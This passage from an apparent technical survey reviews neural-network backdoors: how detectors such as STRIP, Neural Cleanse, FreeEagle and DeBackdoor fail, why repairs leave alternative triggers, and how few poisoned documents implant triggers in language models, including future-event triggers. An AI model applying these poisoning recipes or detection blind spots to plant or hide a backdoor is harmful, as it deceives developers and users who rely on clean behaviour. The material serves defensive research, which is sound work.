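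Neural Cleanse depends on the all-to-one rule in two ways. First, the trigger it finds for the target label is guaranteed to be small only if a single planted trigger sends inputs of every class to that label. Second, its outlier test needs most labels to be clean, because the median otherwise reflects backdoored labels too. On German road signs, detection became very difficult once separate triggers had infected more than 8 of the 43 labels. Neural Cleanse still recovered each trigger, but their small sizes no longer stood out.

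A large trigger weakens the test because its size is no longer unusual. On the road signs, detection failed when the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. In the YouTube network, where moving inputs to a clean label required much larger changes, Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture.

### Triggers that do not work on everyone

Suppose the sunglasses make the model misidentify only the accountant as the director. The backdoor then depends on both the accountant's face and the sunglasses, and STRIP weakens both when it blends another face into the photograph. The model's prediction may therefore change much as it would for a clean photograph. Neural Cleanse has to find a single change that makes the model identify all nine colleagues as the director, and adding the sunglasses no longer does that.

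STRIP and Neural Cleanse may miss an input-dependent trigger, even one with a single target label. A pattern made for one image may stop working when STRIP mixes in another. Neural Cleanse looks for one small mask and one pattern that together work on every image, and there may be no such pair.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a backdoor with seven source classes in CIFAR-10. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered images still had lower scores on average, but a defender with only clean images could not reliably use the difference. Gao and colleagues list such backdoors as a limitation of their method.

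Popovic and colleagues compared several defences on four image datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the datasets, with false-alarm rates of at most 5%. The filter trigger changes the colours of the whole photograph, so its effect on each pixel depends on the photograph.

| Defence | All-to-one, patch | All-to-one, filter | One-to-one, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 44–97% | 0–34% | 0–10% |
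| Neural Cleanse | 75–100% | 13–51% | 0–23% |
| FreeEagle | 97–99% | 79–100% | 71–89% |
| DeBackdoor | 100% | 96–100% | 88–100% |

STRIP and Neural Cleanse, the two older defences, lose most of their effectiveness when either assumption fails. STRIP's 44% is for an ordinary patch on ImageNet photographs, so even against an all-to-one attack, STRIP does not always match its originally reported results. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for other defences from the evaluation that accompanied FreeEagle, so the low rates for STRIP and Neural Cleanse are not independent findings.

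Wang and colleagues had anticipated the one-to-one case and proposed searching every pair of source and target labels separately. This worked on an MNIST network with one such backdoor, but at 14.6 seconds per search, the 1,644,806 pairs in the YouTube network would take about 278 days on one graphics processor. They suggested a faster way to divide up the search but did not evaluate it.

### Detectors that assume less about the label rule

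*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes checking every pair computationally feasible by examining only the last few layers of the network, where a backdoor has to give the trigger's features priority over the features of the true class.

For each label, FreeEagle generates an artificial set of features that the last layers assign to that label with high probability. It then checks whether any other label has an abnormally high probability. An outlier suggests that the network has an unusual connection between the two labels. The defender needs the weights but no images. Fu and colleagues intended the method for operators of model-sharing sites, who often receive networks without data to test them on.

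DeBackdoor, by contrast, works when the defender can only send images to the network and read the output probabilities, and about 32 clean images are enough. But the defender has to know what general kinds of trigger to look for, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters and slight warping.

For each kind, DeBackdoor searches for the trigger with the highest attack success rate. The raw rate is a poor guide for a search, because most small improvements to a trigger don't change any of the 32 labels. Popovic and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth version. Let δ(x) be the target label's probability on the triggered image minus the highest probability of any other label. The smooth success rate over b clean images is

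(1/b) Σ_x 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

An image on which the target label trails by 0.1 now counts for more than one on which it trails by 0.9. Their best value of λ was 0.6, which limits the result to about 65% when δ comes from probabilities, but they report values above 99%, so the printed formula cannot be exactly what they used. They may have computed δ from the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities.

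The search, called simulated annealing, makes a random change to the trigger and keeps it if the smooth rate rises. Early on, it often also keeps changes that lower the rate, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger. Ten thousand steps take about a minute for each label. DeBackdoor then tests each label separately, normally by checking whether the rate exceeds 95%, so the number of other labels with backdoors doesn't matter.

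For one-to-one and all-to-all attacks, Popovic and colleagues run the search on clean images from one class at a time. With 43 road sign classes and a minute per search, checking all 1,806 ordered pairs of classes for patches would take about 30 hours on one processor.

DeBackdoor was also tested on two attacks whose triggers vary with the input. WaNet warps the image slightly, and LIRA uses a trained network to produce faint noise. DeBackdoor's scores perfectly separated clean networks from backdoored ones on three datasets, for both all-to-one and all-to-all rules. It succeeded against LIRA by searching for a fixed noise pattern that the attacker had never used. Networks trained on varying triggers had apparently learned to respond to some fixed ones as well, so an attack that is not input-agnostic by design can still leave an input-agnostic weakness.

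Perfect separation means only that some threshold would have worked. On the road signs, networks with the all-to-all LIRA backdoor had an average smooth success rate of 59.3%, against 10.2% for clean networks. For the average to be that low, more than a third of the backdoored networks must have scored below 95%, so the standard 95% threshold would have missed them. A defender with one network and no examples of backdoored ones would have had little basis for choosing a lower threshold.

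If the search allows large patches, it can mistake a clean network for a backdoored one. On MNIST, patches could be up to 10 by 10 pixels in the 28 by 28 image, which is large enough to redraw a digit. The search could then find a "trigger" for clean networks too, often one that turned other digits into an 8. A high success rate reveals a backdoor only if the permitted changes are too small to make an image of one class look like another.

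### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

LIRA's accidental triggers also suggest that a defender who finds one pattern that activates a backdoor may remove the network's response to that pattern but not to others.

Neural Cleanse uses the trigger it recovers to repair the network. The most successful version takes a sample of the original training data, usually a tenth, and adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of the sampled images while keeping their correct labels. It then trains the network on the sample for one pass. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks.

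Training on clean images alone removed most of the effect in the two Purdue networks, but the attack's success rate stayed above 93% in the four networks with the white square. One of those four was DeepID with YouTube faces. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had removed the sunglasses backdoor from that same combination, also using only clean images. The trigger and the amount of retraining both differed, so either could explain the different results.

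Wang and colleagues also switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. In one Purdue network, this cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The recovered trigger was less than a tenth of the original's size, appeared in a different part of the image, and activated the same backdoor through partly different neurons. A defender who tested the repair with only the recovered trigger would have wrongly concluded that the network was safe.

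Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, examine the reverse case, in which the defender suppresses the original trigger and other patterns continue to work. They start from the network's internal features φ(x). The backdoor direction is the average change that the trigger makes to those features:

d = average of φ(T(x)) − average of φ(x), scaled to length 1

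In one CIFAR-10 network, they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction without changing the pixels. The target label's average probability rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved the features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. Many different pixel changes could move the features the same way, and each could serve as an alternative trigger.

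Abad and colleagues searched for small changes to each image that produced the target label and also moved the image's features along the direction d. They then applied two published repair methods, BAN and NAD, to CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of backdoor.

| Repair | Original trigger after repair | Alternative triggers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8.6–21.1% | 74.2–87.5% |
| NAD | 7.9–10.4% | 63.4–85.0% |

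Their introduction gives a success rate above 90% for alternative triggers after repair, higher than any of these figures. The original trigger's rate is close to the 10% expected from a useless trigger when the count includes the target class, so most of these repairs had succeeded by the usual measure. NAD also had a lot of help from a clean network trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset, which a defender could use instead of the repaired network.

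Abad and colleagues optimised each alternative trigger for a single image with full access to the network, so an alternative trigger does not work on every input. Searches of this kind also produce adversarial examples that fool networks without a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the alternative triggers' success is due to the backdoor. Running the same search on clean networks would settle this, but they do not report doing so. For their clean networks, they report only that the original triggers had no effect.

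They argue that the movement along d shows that the alternatives use the backdoor, but the search directly rewards that movement, so finding it is weak evidence. An ordinary adversarial attack with no such reward also produced the target label on up to 99% of images in the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks at the smallest permitted change, compared with 22% in networks with one of the input-dependent backdoors. Without figures for networks that have no backdoor, it is unclear whether the high rates are unusual.

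Sun and colleagues' substitute patches are better evidence that a backdoor has more than one trigger, because the patches worked across images and failed on clean classifiers. However, Sun and colleagues did not study repaired networks. In the Purdue network, a trigger that works on many images did survive pruning, but it was the original trigger.

Given these results, a low success rate for one known trigger is weak evidence that a repair worked. A better test would run a new search for triggers on the repaired network and compare the result with the same search on a network that was never poisoned. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they planted nine triggers for one label in a road-sign network. One round of detection and repair was effective against only one trigger, but three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. The nine triggers were identical squares in different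 positions, a much simpler set than the family of triggers in *Lilith*.

Repeating the repair with alternative triggers was less successful. Abad and colleagues trained networks to label images containing these triggers correctly, then searched again. On CIFAR-10, the new search still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four kinds of backdoor. This may again be because ordinary networks are easily fooled one image at a time.

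### When the defender's clean images have shifted

All of these defences except FreeEagle rely on clean images, and a defender's images may differ from the data the network was trained on or will later be used on. For example, an office might have only old staff photographs, or a company might test a purchased network on pictures from the internet.

Gao and colleagues drew STRIP's clean images from the same datasets as its test inputs and did not try images from other datasets. The main experiments on Neural Cleanse, DeBackdoor and alternative triggers do not vary the source of the clean images either. Wang and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse works about equally well with training images and test images, but both come from the same dataset. The claims that follow are therefore inferences from how the methods work.

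STRIP looks the most exposed to distribution shift, because its threshold is fixed using the scores of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the threshold of 0.28 is based on a mean clean score of 0.97. If a new camera produced clean photographs with a mean score of 0.70 and the same spread, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 8%. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the defender's clean images scored lower than those seen in deployment, the threshold would be too low and some triggered inputs would pass.

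STRIP's false alarms also depend on which images it blends with the input. Blending a clean photograph of a face with another face means the network could predict either person. If the second image is an empty corridor, the blend may still look like one person, so the label could stay the same and cause a false alarm.

Neural Cleanse should be less sensitive to shifted images because it compares labels with one another. Suppose the network recognises the shifted images only weakly, so that a change half as large would move them to any clean label. In the office example, the sizes for the nine clean labels would halve while the director's stayed at 12, and the director's anomaly index would fall from 3.8 to 3.2, still well above the threshold of 2. With DeBackdoor's fixed threshold of 95%, weak recognition could instead cause false alarms, because patterns could more easily reach a high success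 rate on a clean network.

Neither search can be expected to find a trigger that does not work on the defender's images. Liang and colleagues' small patch failed on ordinary photographs when the model had learned it only on redrawn pictures. A defender who searched such a model using photographs might find nothing unusual, even though the patch could still work on pictures in the style of the poisoned data. Testing on several kinds of clean image would reduce this risk, but the defender would have to repeat the search for each kind.

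FreeEagle avoids the problem by using no images, but its artificial features may not resemble any that a real image produces. It can reveal a suspicious link between two labels without showing which images, if any, would activate that link.

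## Triggers that work on any prompt in language models

A language model continues a piece of text, called a prompt, one token at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The all-to-one setting still applies to language models. The input x becomes a prompt, the trigger function T adds a phrase to it, and the target label becomes a target behaviour, such as answering in German regardless of the question. The vision-language models that captioned every triggered photograph "banana" fall between classification and open-ended behaviour, because they could write anything but the attacker wanted one fixed word.

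Someone now has to decide whether a piece of text shows the behaviour. Let B(g) be 1 if the text g shows it and 0 if not. Then

Attack success rate = Pr[ B(g) = 1 ],  where the model writes g in response to T(x)

The same rate on prompts without the trigger should be close to zero. A fair test also leaves out prompts that ask for German anyway, which corresponds to the condition y ≠ t. Because the model samples tokens at random, the attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next with the same triggered prompt.

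B is easy to compute for some behaviours and hard for others. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately planted a harmless switch from English to French. It uses this model partly because a change of language is much easier to measure precisely than the harmfulness of an answer. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) detected German answers with an ordinary language classifier, but they needed another language model to judge whether answers were in the manner of the 19th century, and they found that judge too lenient.

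The trigger can also be a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic, as in earlier work listed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Gu and colleagues' P(x), which is 1 whenever an input has some property, describes these triggers better than T(x) does, because a prompt can have a style or a topic without anyone having added it.

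### Gibberish from 250 documents

Language models learn mostly in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they predict the next token in a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of this text, but for a large model even 0.1% is an enormous amount.

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

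The behaviour was harmless: after the trigger phrase, the model should write gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity. If the model gave probability p_i to the i-th of the n tokens it wrote, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i )

The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the two perplexities. A perplexity of 50 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if choosing evenly among 50 tokens. Judging from the outputs, they considered text visibly degraded when perplexity rose by more than 50.

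The table gives the approximate increase at the end of training with 250 poisoned documents. The figures come from charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, which it conducted with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
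| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of about 22 from the first row to the last, but the attack does not get weaker. The smallest model is the least affected, so "near-constant" slightly overstates the result at 250 documents. With 500 documents, all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

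The timing supports the same conclusion. Whether the training text contained 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the models began to produce gibberish after training on 100 to 190 of them. The attack never worked with 100 poisoned documents, though those runs may have stopped just short of the number needed. They also show that an odd phrase at the end of a prompt does not by itself make a trained model write nonsense.

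An average perplexity increase of 400 does not show how often the attack succeeded, because it could come from moderate gibberish on every prompt or extreme gibberish on some of them.

### Why a count can matter more than a share

In the main experiment, model size and clean text grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets any dilution by the extra clean text. The constant number of poisoned examples needed could therefore result from two effects that cancel. The runs on half and double the text keep the model size fixed, but they vary the clean text only fourfold.

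A fine-tuning experiment separates the two better. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage of training on chosen examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German when a question contained the trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each dataset, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned examples needed therefore fell about a hundredfold from the smallest dataset to the largest, while the model stayed the same.

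They fitted a formula to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

Attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to the formula, an 80% success rate requires about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. Both counts are below the measured range, so the formula is better evidence of the weak effect of n than of the exact counts.

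The formula for the weights in the office lock suggests why clean data matters so little. Clean photographs without sunglasses leave the weight from the sunglasses unchanged, and clean documents without the trigger phrase similarly do little to counteract what the model learns from poisoned ones. They do have some effect, because real networks use the same weights for many purposes. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models further on clean pretraining data, a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

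In the same formula, each change is proportional to the step size, and the results are consistent with this. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones at the largest step size tested and 90 at a step size 16 times smaller. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore constant only for a given way of training.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In their main experiment, they instructed one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones written for other users without the instruction. It answered in German 72% of the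 time when the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain this, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues obtained a similar result with MNIST digits, which makes the reason easier to see. They took a network trained on clean digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7, together with clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified patched 0s to 4s as 7 almost every time. But the patch worked on only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never had the patch in training. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the patch worked on 60.5% of those other digits.

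Without those clean images, both "the patch means 7" and "a digit from 0 to 4 means 7" fit the training data. The clean images contradict the second rule. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, which fit both rules, lowered the rate to 6.2%. An input-agnostic trigger therefore depends on clean data as well as on varied poisoned samples. The 2017 attackers did not have to add clean data because the victim's training set already contained it.

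Clarke and colleagues put the idea into a simple regression model with one feature for the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c) ]

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and the constants a and c describe how strongly training resists putting weight on the task and the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean ones. The measured rates were 0% and 72%, but the constants were picked to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the close match is only weak evidence for the formula.

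When clean data is plentiful, the last term almost vanishes and L depends only on n_p. This may be the case in pretraining, where text without the trigger is never scarce. If so, the two studies agree that clean data helps until there is enough contrast between text with and without the trigger, and that only n_p matters after that.

Clarke and colleagues found that when very few poisoned examples were mixed with very many clean ones, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The formula does not predict this, and it does not explain why 50,000 or more poisoned examples alone were enough for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

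### Five photographs and 250 documents

In 2017, Chen and colleagues also used few poisoned images, either five copies of one photograph or 57 faces in sunglasses, among hundreds of thousands of images. But they used only one collection of faces and never varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. Their results therefore show that a small number can be enough, but not that the number needed stays the same as the dataset grows.

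The two counts are also not directly comparable, because the face recogniser was trained on the same images repeatedly. Chen and colleagues trained it for 450 passes and drew only 90 images of each person in every pass. For an average target, those 90 probably included about one copy of the photograph, or about ten of the faces in sunglasses. Over the whole training, the photograph was therefore used roughly 450 times, or the faces 4,500 times. Souly and colleagues' language models were trained on each poisoned document once, so they needed fewer exposures to poisoned data than the face recogniser did.

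A classifier learns one label from each image, but a language model learns to predict every token in a document. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Anthropic also points out that an attacker who can guarantee that one web page gets into the training data can make that page longer.

Another difference is that a face recogniser's training data includes clean pictures of the target person, so the poisoned pictures make up a share of the images under that name. There is no equivalent share to compare when the target is gibberish, because it has no clean examples.

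### Later tests of the constant count

Most of the evidence from 2026 supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but doesn't support any particular threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a model that could use software tools, with varying amounts of poisoned and clean data. No backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, reaching that rate became common. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run.

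The necessary count therefore varies widely between experiments.

| Study and model | Training stage | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Pretraining | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | 50–90 |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | Resumed pretraining | About 4,100 |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | About 500 |
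| *SilentCall*, Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 |

The Pythia figure is for a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a public model from three points, the last of which came after four times as much clean text as the first. From each point, four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 samples, about 4,100 in total, were enough for the attack to work well. Some of the difference from 250 comes from concentrating the poisoned samples in so few batches. In related tests, the attack needed more poisoned samples when they were densely packed, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. Still, the figure shows that 250 is not a general constant.

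*ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across models either. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and worked well in those with 7, 12 and 70 billion, but it worked only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model something complicated, because the tested behaviour was gibberish and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues and Anthropic both acknowledge this limit. It is a serious one, because gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a model could learn, and a model can produce it without taking account of the rest of the prompt.

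The poisoned share still matters for ordinary performance. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that models became worse at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε grew, by an amount roughly proportional to a power of ε. They studied general corruption at much higher shares, without backdoors. If the pattern holds at very low shares, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage to ordinary performance in a larger collection and is harder to notice.

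### What later training removes

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This post-training may remove a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues simulated post-training for the language-switch attack by training poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. The test favours the defender, since every example opposes the behaviour the attacker planted. A developer who didn't know about the language switch would have no particular reason to include such examples. Souly and colleagues did not try this on the gibberish models, and they say they have not assessed realistic post-training.

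Other results conflict on whether larger models are safer from poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned discussions made models favour one answer over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. However, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, backdoors survived ordinary post-training more often in larger models.

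The trigger may explain the difference. The poisoned discussions seem to have shifted answers to ordinary prompts, so post-training could correct those answers directly. Post-training does not directly correct behaviour that appears only after a trigger if its data lacks that trigger. No experiment has yet compared poisoning with and without a trigger in the same models.

### Later events as the trigger

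*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) studies a trigger that lies in what the prompt discusses, so nobody has to add it. Souly and colleagues list it among topic triggers, with events after the model's deployment as the topic. In Gu and colleagues' notation, P(x) is 1 when the prompt discusses an event too recent to be in the training data.

Distribution shift can interfere with triggers such as glasses and stickers, but when a backdoor responds to news, the shift itself is the trigger. The closest work from 2017 is *Neural Trojans*, where printed digits activated a trojan in a network whose buyer expected handwritten ones. That attack required the attacker to supply the printed digits, whereas a model can encounter news without the attacker's involvement.

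Such a backdoor would pass clean validation because tests that a developer assembles from existing text contain no later events, just as clean images contain no bright pixel in a corner that is always dark. After release, users would set off the behaviour without knowing it. The attacker would lose control over who saw it, because it would appear for everyone who asked about the news, and someone would probably report it.

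A model has no built-in access to the date, so it would have to infer from a prompt's contents that the events are new. It seems likely to mistake some obscure events from before the end of training for new ones, and some routine later events, such as another annual budget, for old ones. A test of precision would therefore need little-known old events as well as recent ones, much as Chen and colleagues tried the wrong glasses and Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger. A developer could also look for the backdoor before release by testing the model on invented news dated after the training period.
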